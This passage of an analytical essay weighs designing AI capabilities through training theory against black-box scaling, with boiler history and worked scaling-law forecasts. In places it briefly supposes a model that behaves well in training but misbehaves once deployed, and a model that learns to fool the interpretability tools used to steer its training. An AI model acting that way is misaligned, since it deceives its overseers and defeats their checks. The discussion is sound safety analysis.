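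*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a statement by Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting models, proposes to design models by controlling what gradient descent learns from each example, and rejects the idea of writing weights by hand. A model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang, for example, gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants developers to be able to keep the arithmetic and drop the slang. Hoogland hopes for similar control through carefully planned changes to the training data, an approach known as patterning.

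### Equal scores, different computations

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that training data usually don't determine which of many solutions a network will learn. For example, a tiny network that has to detect cows might output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if a photograph shows a cow and $x_2$ is 1 if it shows grass. If cows and grass always appear together in the data, every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ gives a perfect score. But for a cow on a beach, the output is $w_1$, which could be 1, 0 or anything else. Gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero raises them equally and stops at one half each, so the training process determines which of the perfect solutions the network learns.

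The argument for design then runs as follows:

1. A network's behaviour in new situations depends on the computation it has learned.
2. Networks that compute differently can score alike on the training data and on every test that developers run.
3. Users will put the network in situations that the tests did not cover.
4. Good scores therefore do not establish how the network will behave in use, and developers who need to know must learn which computation forms and how to influence it.

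Testing can still help, since one photograph of a cow on a beach would have distinguished the networks. But somebody has to think of that photograph, and nobody has a list of all the shortcuts a large language model could take. In Hoogland's worst case, a model behaves well throughout training and misbehaves once deployed, and more tests of the same kind would not expose it.

Better data might not be enough either. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that training on limited data can favour a simpler solution that fits slightly worse, even if the intended behaviour is the single best fit. Their mathematics describes Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible parameters by how well they explain the data. Gradient descent does not do this, but they cite an experiment in which small transformers approached a simpler solution before settling on a more complex one.

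The argument is weakest in its last step, from understanding to design. A developer who could read the computation inside finished networks could reject bad networks without knowing how to make good ones, because design also requires knowing how data shape the computation. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that developers already try to shape it without that knowledge whenever they fine-tune a model on chosen examples or reward the answers people prefer. They concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

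### The steam-engine comparison

Hoogland argues from history that trial and error works for engineers while failures do little damage, but that a useful technology eventually reaches conditions where failures do serious damage and past experience is a poor guide. Engineers then need theory, and Hoogland thinks AI is approaching that point. In Hoogland's telling, a boiler explosion on a steamboat at Norwich in 1817 led Parliament to set up a committee, which recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics followed within decades. In AI, tests for dangerous capabilities correspond to the pressure tests, and a theory of learning would correspond to thermodynamics.

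The historical record fits this only partly. Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, lists eleven deaths, while Hoogland lists ten. Hansard also reports that the committee blamed a badly built boiler and "the obstinacy of a person who persisted in loading the safety valve". So the boat already had a valve, but someone had kept it from working. This diagnosis required no theory of heat, and neither did the bill that followed, which would have barred steamboats from carrying passengers until an engineer had certified the boiler and its valves.

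Thermodynamics did not stop the boiler explosions either. According to Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, engineers quickly learned a great deal about thermodynamics and the action of steam in the cylinder, but they understood little about how pressure built up in the boiler or how corrosion weakened it, so their safety devices failed. Accident rates fell rapidly only after engineers understood steam generation, well after the middle of the century.

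Progress was slower still in the United States. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) was founded in 1880, and its *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports more than 2,000 boiler explosions in the society's first decade. The country had about 100,000 boilers in 1890, so roughly one in 500 exploded each year. Typical pressures had risen from 30 to 80 pounds per square inch since 1850, and there were few consistent rules for operating boilers. ASME published its first boiler code in 1914. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) likewise describes many decades in which designers and operators learned mostly from accidents.

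The comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Hoogland's. Theory helped once it described the part that was failing, and even then safety also depended on rules and inspection. In neural network training, the counterpart of the boiler is the formation of particular capabilities. Scaling laws do not predict this, so they look more like the theory of the cylinder.

The steam engine's governor, a spinning device that holds the engine's speed steady, is a better precedent. James Watt completed its design in 1788. *Complexity Engineering* (Buchli and Costa Santini, 2005) recounts how engineers built such feedback devices by trial and error until the mid-1800s, when mathematical analysis showed that their instabilities came from feedback in general, not from steam. Later theorems established what no controller could do. The paper mentions projects that could have saved millions of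 dollars had their engineers known these theorems. A proof that no dataset of a certain kind can produce a given capability would save AI developers money in the same way.

### Whether design would cost less

The economic argument is the simplest to state and has the least evidence behind it:

1. Training runs are expensive, and developers find out what a run has produced mainly by testing the result.
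2. Developers who understood the effects of their data and objectives could get a chosen capability in fewer runs.
3. The savings would exceed the cost of gaining and applying that understanding.
4. Design would therefore be cheaper than waiting for the capability to appear.

Goodfire describes current practice as guess-and-check and a training run as an "astronomically expensive lottery ticket". It says that an expert's written comment contains far more information than a single reward number, and that conventional training throws most of this information away. But Goodfire has a commercial interest in the argument for design, and it gives no figures for how much information is lost.

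A rough calculation shows what those figures would have to be. Suppose a run costs $C$ and produces the wanted capability with probability $p$, so that repeated attempts cost $C/p$ on average. Research into design costs $F$ once, makes each run more expensive by a fraction $h$, and raises the probability of success to $q$. Design is then cheaper if

$$F + \frac{(1+h)\,C}{q} < \frac{C}{p}.$$

With $p = 0.2$, $q = 0.5$ and $h = 0.1$, waiting costs $5C$ and designed runs cost $2.2C$, so the research yields a net saving if it costs less than $2.8C$. If ordinary runs already succeed 80 per cent of the time, even a perfect design method saves only $0.15C$.

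For many capabilities, the second case is probably closer to the truth. One pretraining run produces many abilities together, so waiting for one more takes few additional resources. Design looks more attractive for abilities that ordinary training rarely produces, or produces only along with something unwanted. Spreading $F$ over many capabilities would also help, if what researchers learn about one applies to the next.

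### Inverse design

Scientists usually start from small-scale rules and work out the large-scale behaviour. Inverse design starts from a desired large-scale property and solves for small-scale rules that produce it. Hoogland notes that physicists can do this for some materials, starting from a list of optical or magnetic properties and deriving a recipe for the laboratory.

Varley and Bongard (2026), in *From description to design*, did it for simulated systems of 100 coupled oscillators. Each oscillator goes round a cycle at its own natural speed $\omega_i$, and the others speed it up or slow it down:

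$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\,\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the oscillator's position in its cycle, $N$ is 100 and $A_{ij}$ is the strength with which oscillator $j$ affects oscillator $i$. The oscillators in such systems tend to synchronize. Producing more interesting behavior requires choosing about 10,000 couplings, and the effect of each one depends on the others.

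Varley and Bongard used gradient descent to set every coupling and natural speed in a system. They first picked a measure of collective behaviour. In each round, they ran eight copies of the system from random starting positions for 3,000 time steps, averaged the measure over the copies, calculated the gradient backwards through the simulation, and adjusted the couplings and speeds. Each design took 600 rounds. The procedure closely resembles network training, except that it optimises a measure of the system's collective behaviour instead of its errors on a task.

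One target was dual total correlation, which is low when the oscillators move independently and when they all move in lockstep. It is high when the group's behavior is varied but the oscillators share much of that variation. Across 100 systems, the average rose from 19 to 294 nats. Another target was four separate groups of 25 oscillators. The average squared correlation within groups, minus the average across groups, rose from 0.02 to 0.38.

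Some designs withstood disturbance much better than others. Dual total correlation stayed at about 303 nats after random shifts in the oscillators' positions. Varley and Bongard also designed systems whose degree of synchrony, measured by the order parameter, varies over time. In these systems, the same shifts reduced the variance of the order parameter from 0.0026 to 0.001, compared with 0.0006 in systems with random couplings.

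These oscillator systems are much smaller than a language model, and they differ in other ways too. The oscillators perform no task. Their target properties have exact formulas that gradient descent can use, whereas nobody has a formula for the internal structure that multi-step reasoning requires. A score on reasoning problems is easy to define, but using one brings back the problem of equal scores. Varley and Bongard could also set every coupling directly. A developer who changes the training data controls the weights only indirectly, and would have to carry the same calculation back through an entire training run.

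The method can also produce a specified large-scale property without explaining how it arises. When Varley and Bongard optimised a system of oscillators so that its two halves jointly shared more information than their individual pairs of oscillators did, the optimiser made the couplings between the halves stronger than those within them, even though the oscillators' behaviour was less closely related across the halves. They found no explanation for this in the literature. Designing systems this way is closer to black-box optimisation than to the science-based engineering that Hoogland has in mind.

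Much smaller systems can be fully understood. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) design systems that move between a few states with known probabilities. They design each system so that exactly one coarse description, which groups states together, adds to an account of what causes what. Even a system with eight states has 4,140 possible groupings to check.

### Specification, guarantees and misuse

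Buchli and Costa Santini identify a difficulty in engineering self-organising systems. Of the $N$ variables that describe such a system, the engineer constrains $N_c$ and leaves the other $N_u = N - N_c$ to the system's own dynamics. As $N_c$ approaches $N$, no self-organisation remains. If $N_c$ is small, it becomes hard to specify what the system should do. By the same reasoning, a developer who fixed every circuit in a neural network would lose the main benefit of training, which is that it finds solutions nobody knows how to write down.

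Their remedy is to constrain a few well-chosen variables and leave the rest free. In the cow detector, forcing $w_2$ to zero is enough, because training then brings $w_1$ to 1 without constraining it. The tradeoff may also be less strict than it sounds. When Varley and Bongard required the average coupling strength to stay near its starting value, dual total correlation ended at 337 nats, slightly higher than the 326 nats reached without the requirement. Buchli and Costa Santini had only planned to test their principle on a simple model, so the steepness of the tradeoff for neural networks remains unknown.

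Even a successful design needs someone to guarantee that it works. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, Ronald and Sipper ask who would sign a guarantee that a neural network will always read a customer's handwriting. They imagine a face scanner that recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3 per cent at the entrance to city hall, where the lighting is different. Its engineer can blame the lighting but cannot explain what went wrong in the neurons and weights, and can only retrain the network on site. Ronald and Sipper recommend extremely rigorous testing because such products lack the well-understood models that classical engineers use to determine where a design stops being reliable.

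Buchli and Costa Santini answer that all engineering guarantees are statistical, and that people relied on cattle and electricity long before fully understanding them. That is true, but a statistical guarantee holds only for conditions like those of the tests. The scanner's 98.5 per cent, for example, was correct for the laboratory. Design could add knowledge of which changes in conditions matter.

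The history of boilers shows that a guarantee is possible without complete knowledge. In 1865 a boiler explosion destroyed the Mississippi steamship *Sultana*, and more than 1,500 people died. An insurance company opened in Hartford the next year, and Design World reports that its inspectors set high standards for construction. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* reports that American boiler manufacturers later adopted the company's 1888 standards. However, the insurer could learn from thousands of similar boilers, and no such record exists for a new AI model.

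Designing capabilities could even make models harder to inspect. If developers use a tool for reading a model's internals to steer training, the model may learn to produce the readings they want, and the tool would no longer provide an independent check. Goodfire suggests using some tools for training and keeping others for the final inspection. It acknowledges that this solution is hypothetical and that tools that share an assumption may miss the same problems.

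The objection about misuse is harder to answer, partly because, as Hoogland points out in arguing for design, alignment techniques are capability techniques with different data. Reinforcement learning trains reasoning when the reward comes from an automatic mathematics checker, and agreeable behaviour when it comes from human preferences. A reliable method for producing chosen capabilities could therefore probably also train a model to break into computers. The same knowledge helps with prevention, since a developer who knows which data produce a skill knows what to leave out. But the developer has to close off every route to the dangerous skill, while an attacker needs only one that works.

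The economic argument makes this worse, because the cost of training limits who can build a highly capable model. If design reduces that cost for careful developers, it also reduces it for anyone else who learns the method. Goodfire replies that others are already racing towards superintelligence, so alignment techniques that might keep up should be accelerated. It adds that it is not trying to build self-improving AI. This explains the company's aims but doesn't limit what others could do with its methods. A stronger reply is that ordinary training already produces dangerous capabilities, sometimes without anyone intending it. Design would then reduce the overall danger only if it helped developers remove such capabilities more than it helped others add them.

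## The argument that black-box optimisation is enough

Developers built the language models of 2026 with very little theory of how capabilities form. Simon and colleagues, who are trying to create such a theory, concede that people discovered today's training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little role in everyday practice. Defenders of black-box optimisation see no pressing need to change this. They think developers can test each model and forecast the next one by extending the trend from existing models.

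### The Bitter Lesson and the results of 2026

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that over 70 years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods using more computing power eventually did better. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, when many researchers were still trying to capture how people understand the game. Search combined with learning from self-play did the same in Go about two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods replaced models of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

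Sutton's explanation is that search and learning keep improving as computing power gets cheaper, whereas a researcher's insight does not. He also argues that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover such complexity. This is a reason to doubt that what forms inside a network has a simple description. The chess and speech examples are weaker evidence against a theory of training, because the researchers whose approach lost had written knowledge of chess or speech into their programs. A theory of training would be knowledge about gradient descent, one of the general methods Sutton recommends.

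Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes current practice similarly in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He writes that developers mostly do not design abilities from scratch, but harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data, which is a simpler and less interpretable process. Compressing text and predicting it are equivalent tasks, because an efficient code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token that the model gave probability $p$. A loss of 0.9 nats per token therefore corresponds to storing the text at 1.3 bits per token.

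The results of 2026 are the best evidence for this position. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), an unreleased model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August the company followed this with ten results on long-standing open problems. In October it published full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of complete solutions at 63 per cent, with special cases solved in another 27 per cent. On average, a result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Obtaining these results did not require knowing which circuits carry out a proof, or having a theory of mathematical reasoning, which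 still does not exist.

The same record is much weaker evidence about prediction. OpenAI found the unit-distance disproof while evaluating a model it had already trained. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier announcement had reported a success rate of 45 per cent on open problems. Applied to 4,000 problems, that rate gives 1,800 solutions, nearly five times the actual number. The two sets of problems presumably differed in difficulty, so this was never a fair forecast, but it shows that a success rate means little unless we know which problems were tested.

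Defenders can reply that finding out afterwards is often good enough. A developer can test a model before release and at checkpoints during training, which takes little compute compared with training. If a dangerous ability appears at one checkpoint, the developer can stop. This plan is reasonable if someone has thought to test for the ability and the test brings it out. The second condition is not easily met. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7 per cent with software that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A developer who ran only the first test would have badly underestimated the model.

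### A forecast in two steps

The easiest way to judge the claim that forecasting needs only trends is to make a forecast. The usual method predicts the loss from computing power and then the test score from the loss, without needing any information about the network's internals.

The first step relies on scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, data and model size. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

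$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A_N}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant $E$, about 1.69 nats in their fit, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since text is partly unpredictable. Training takes roughly $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations. If a developer splits each budget between parameters and data in the best way, the two fractions shrink at the same rate, and the formula becomes

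$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{0.34 \times 0.28}{0.34 + 0.28} \approx 0.15.$$

The second step fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose losses are known:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = g + \frac{1-g}{1 + e^{\,k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here $g$ is the score from guessing, $L_0$ is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between guessing and perfect, and $k$ sets how steeply the score rises.

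Suppose a developer trains three small models with $10^{20}$, $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ operations and measures losses of 2.700, 2.408 and 2.201 nats. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.292 and the second by 0.207, about 0.71 times as much. Under a power law, each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.71 times as much as the one before. This gives $\alpha = 0.15$, and subtracting all further reductions from 2.201 gives a floor $E$ of 1.70. A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations, a hundred times the largest run so far, should reach a loss of 1.951 nats.

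If $L_0 = 1.95$ and $k = 40$, the planned model should score 49 per cent on a test where guessing scores zero. This curve rises from 10 to 90 per cent as compute increases about twentyfold, which is not unusually abrupt. In the GPT-3 family, the score on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 per cent as the number of parameters increased by a factor of 13.

Suppose the third small run had, by chance, a loss of 2.211 instead of 2.201. The same calculation would then predict a loss of 1.989 for the large model and a score of 17 per cent. If the third run's loss had instead been 2.191, the forecast would have been 1.911 nats and 83 per cent. An error of half a per cent in one measurement therefore changes the predicted loss by 2 per cent and the predicted score by more than 30 points.

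Calculus explains the second jump. With $g = 0$, the slope of the curve is

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{Acc}}{dL} = -k\,\mathrm{Acc}\,(1 - \mathrm{Acc}),$$

which is largest at a score of 50 per cent. There, each 0.01 nats is worth 10 points in this example, whereas at a score of 2 per cent it is worth less than one. The forecast is therefore least reliable at the very moment when the capability is appearing. Training more small models would average out some of the noise, and real forecasters do this.

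The error looks smaller when measured as time until the model passes the test. Forecasting 1.989 nats instead of 1.951 is equivalent to underestimating the compute budget by a factor of about 2.6. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, that shifts the forecast by around eight months. Whether an error of that size is tolerable depends on the decision, but a date that is eight months off is much more useful than a range of 17 to 83 per cent.

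The example also assumed that the developer knew $L_0$ and $k$. The developer could not have estimated them from the three small models, because all three score practically zero. Even adding a fourth model with $10^{23}$ operations would not determine them. The table compares the curve above with a gentler one, with $k = 20$ and $L_0 = 1.845$.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss (nats) | Score on the steep curve | Score on the gentle curve |
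|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 2.700 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| $10^{21}$ | 2.408 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| $10^{22}$ | 2.201 | under 0.01% | 0.08% |
| $10^{23}$ | 2.055 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.951 | 49% | 11% |

On a 1,000-question test, the third model would get about one question right under the gentle curve and none under the steep one. No realistic amount of testing on these four models would let a developer reliably choose between the curves, yet their forecasts for the fifth model differ by a factor of more than four.

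### How such forecasts have performed

The method has had successes. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems in a subset of a standard benchmark, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. Meta used the two-step method for its largest Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the forecast for a benchmark of school science questions extended over four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the result. However, Meta's second step also used larger models from the previous generation, which helped to locate the S-curve. A developer would have no such models when forecasting an ability that no existing model has.

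Akshita Bhagia and colleagues (2024) tested the method more openly in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a set of small models using about 1 per cent of the compute of two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice tests, they predicted the scores of both targets to within two percentage points. Their errors were larger on other tests, where scores also fluctuated more between checkpoints.

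Four tests are a small sample, and scaling looks less predictable in a broader one. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how test scores change with pretraining loss. They found smooth, predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. On other tasks, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the whole pattern. So when a published forecast turns out well, it matters how the forecaster chose the task and whether they chose it before the results came in.

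Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) looked for an earlier signal in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They took models that could do no better than guess on a task and fine-tuned them on examples of it. Across a series of models, fine-tuning makes the ability emerge in weaker models, and more examples move the point of emergence further. They varied the number of examples, fitted how the point shifts, and extrapolated back to models with no fine-tuning. Using small models, they could in some cases predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability.

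This partly solves the problem in the table, since fine-tuning produces non-zero scores where ordinary testing produces only zeros. But a factor of four is a short range, given that the steep curve in the worked example needs twenty times the compute to climb from 10 to 90 per cent. The developer must also already have a task and a set of examples for it, so the method can't predict abilities that nobody has thought of.

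All of these forecasts concern finished models of different sizes. Applying them within a single run requires assuming that a half-trained large model behaves like a finished small one with the same loss. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found support for this assumption in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared models of several sizes, including intermediate checkpoints, and found that models with the same pretraining loss had about the same test scores. On some tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then rose. This threshold applies only to their data and tokeniser, so another developer would have to find it again.

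This is probably the best result from theory-free forecasting on emergence during training, because the loss curve of a run in progress is easy to extend a little way. Developers can watch the loss and start testing intensively when it gets near the threshold. But someone must first have trained a model past the threshold to know where it is.

### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published a chart of the loss of OpenAI's main base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. The chart starts with GPT-3.5 and ends with GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own code that the models had not seen in training. Pachocki proposes that developers use this loss, also called log-perplexity, to compare models and set shared safety standards.

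The chart plots losses against dates but does not show which abilities appear at which loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the publication, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted where on the loss axis particular capabilities would fall. This is a fair objection to treating a loss forecast as a capability forecast. Du and colleagues' threshold does not answer it, because they found the threshold by testing models on either side of it.

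Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. They fitted two straight lines to the published models, excluding the internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

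A scaling law predicts the opposite of such a break. If compute grows at a steady rate $g$, so that $C = C_0 e^{gt}$, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\alpha g\,(L - E).$$

The loss declines more slowly as it approaches its floor, so compute alone could make the decline seven times as steep only if $g$ rose at least sevenfold. Compute that had been growing fourfold a year would have to start growing more than 16,000-fold a year. The recipe must therefore have changed, unless the measurement is misleading. The chart doesn't separate the effects of compute and recipe, which is presumably why Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes that it showed training compute on the horizontal axis.

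Anthropic's experience also suggests that capability depends on more than compute. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, in many cases far fewer. Some of those models advanced the state of the art.

One mundane explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from about March 2026 then put two years of accumulated research into use at once. This would explain both the unusually flat line before the break and the steep line after it. I found no published details that would settle this, but the timing fits.

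The break could also be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions that OpenAI's set of unseen code is small, that the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the philosopher Toby Ord distrusts the curve's shape for such reasons. Recent models also train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. There is some evidence that the break is not purely an artefact. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

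Whatever the cause, anyone who relied on the old trend would have badly underestimated the fall in loss. Extending that trend from February to November 2026 gives a fall of 0.017 nats, while the new slope gives 0.117. The difference of 0.10 nats would lift a model on the steep curve of the worked example from 10 to 86 per cent. This comparison is only illustrative, because 0.10 nats on OpenAI's code need not have the same effect as 0.10 nats on general text. The fitted line summarised how loss had fallen under past recipes, so a forecaster could have foreseen the break only by knowing something about the next recipe.

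### Capability gains that the loss does not register

The second step of the forecast also has a problem, because pretraining loss only measures the stage before reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in a reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

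Kaplan's figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces in Japanese, make the gap easy to see. The capability score is Anthropic's own index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scores 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet have nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. No single S-curve can pass through such points, because an S-curve has only one score for each loss.

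*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) measured how quickly the curve relating loss to capability shifts over time. It covered 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula based on each base model's loss and the model's release date accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models of this kind. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than lower loss, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 per cent.

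Ivanov's formula is itself a theory-free forecast, and it fits well by the standards of this subject. It also eases the worry about code, because losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data produced similar results. But the yearly rise combines everything the loss doesn't capture, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at the time of use. The rise may not continue at the same rate, and Ivanov doubts that it would carry over straightforwardly to the leading closed models.

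Loss can also change without any change in ability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text that contains one, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Kaplan raises a related worry in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), that a developer facing a limit on loss could easily make its model's loss worse. The report also describes a more serious concern, that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of environments for that stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If so, pretraining loss does not capture the effects of a stage of training that can produce dangerous behaviour.

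### Extending capability trends directly

In 2026, extending the trend in capability scores over time would have worked better than forecasting from the loss. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's index has a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that the balance between this skill and pretraining has shifted over time. On that hypothesis, gains from one source took over when gains from the other slowed, which kept the overall trend fairly straight.

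However, that trend had already broken once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities sped up on three of four measures at around the time reasoning models appeared, when developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. The exception was an index built from a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist adds that the slope of the Epoch index roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 but not until late 2025 for Anthropic. Perhaps each company's trend steepened when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, a forecaster could have predicted Anthropic's break from OpenAI's, but only with some idea of what caused it.

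METR's time horizon shows how much such a change matters. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks on which a model reaches a given success rate. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the estimated doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half when METR looked only at recent models. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of 11 at the first rate and about 116 at the second.

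The newer trend seems fairly robust as a description of the benchmark. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

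Capability scores may be a poorer guide to work inside the companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons derived from these scores with data that OpenAI and Google had published about internal use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so the two measures may not describe the same ability, but anyone predicting what a model will do in practice still has to account for the difference. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, which is a problem for the black-box approach because it relies on such measurements.

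Broad indexes also average over many tasks, which makes their trends smooth but obscures performance on any one task. A reader cannot tell from a score of 149 whether a model can find a flaw in a particular kind of software. An index of finished models also cannot be used to identify the training step at which an ability appeared.

### Whether a theory could do better

These failures do not show that a theory would succeed. Some sceptics think neural networks are too complicated for a theory, and others think a theory would not matter even if it existed. Simon and colleagues address both objections in their case for learning mechanics.

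Simon and colleagues answer the charge of impossibility by arguing that researchers can measure everything that happens in training and can cope with its complexity by predicting averages, as physicists do. Older learning theory often sought worst-case guarantees, but large networks performed far better than those guarantees could explain. Simon and colleagues aim instead to predict the typical case accurately, which is a different and possibly easier task.

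They answer the charge that theory is unimportant with precedents and applications. Besides the steam engine, they cite the aeroplane, which people built before aerodynamics was mature and later improved with its help. In deep learning, they credit theory with the transfer of settings from small models to large ones, guidance on how to allocate compute, and some optimisers and methods for tracing outputs back to training data. They also argue that governments will find it difficult to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

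Sceptics reply that this list is short for a field with such elaborate mathematics. Most of the theory explains phenomena that experimenters had already found, and engineers who train large language models report little use for it. The main exception is the transfer of settings between model sizes, but engineers can get much of the same guidance from simple linear models or plain experiments. Scaling laws are even weaker evidence of the theory's success, because researchers fitted them to data before anyone could derive them, and defenders of black-box optimisation can equally claim them.

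A deeper objection is that what a network learns depends on its data. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* that ordinary image networks can perfectly memorise randomly assigned labels. The same networks and update rule therefore produce useful knowledge from real labels and none from random ones. A theory has to identify the structure in the data that makes the difference, and the structure of a trillion tokens of text is much harder to describe than gradient descent. The sceptic may add that coarse averages would not reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned, so even a successful learning mechanics could leave safety researchers without the information they most need.

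Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws, which predicted the planets' motions well without explaining them. The comparison suggests how a theory might still be useful. Newton's theory also predicted the planets' slight departures from Kepler's ellipses, because it implied that planets pull on one another. An equivalent theory of training would let developers calculate, before a run, how a new recipe changes $\alpha$ and $E$, or where $L_0$ lies for an ability that no model yet has. Even Pachocki's proposal leaves a role for this kind of knowledge. As Kaplan summarises it, developers would agree not to cross a given limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

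## Whether sudden gains are real and whether their timing is random

Any forecast needs a well-defined event. If an ability looks sudden only because of how researchers score it, it is better to predict the underlying smooth improvement. If chance partly decides when a jump happens, even a correct theory of training could get the timing wrong in a particular run.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates jumps

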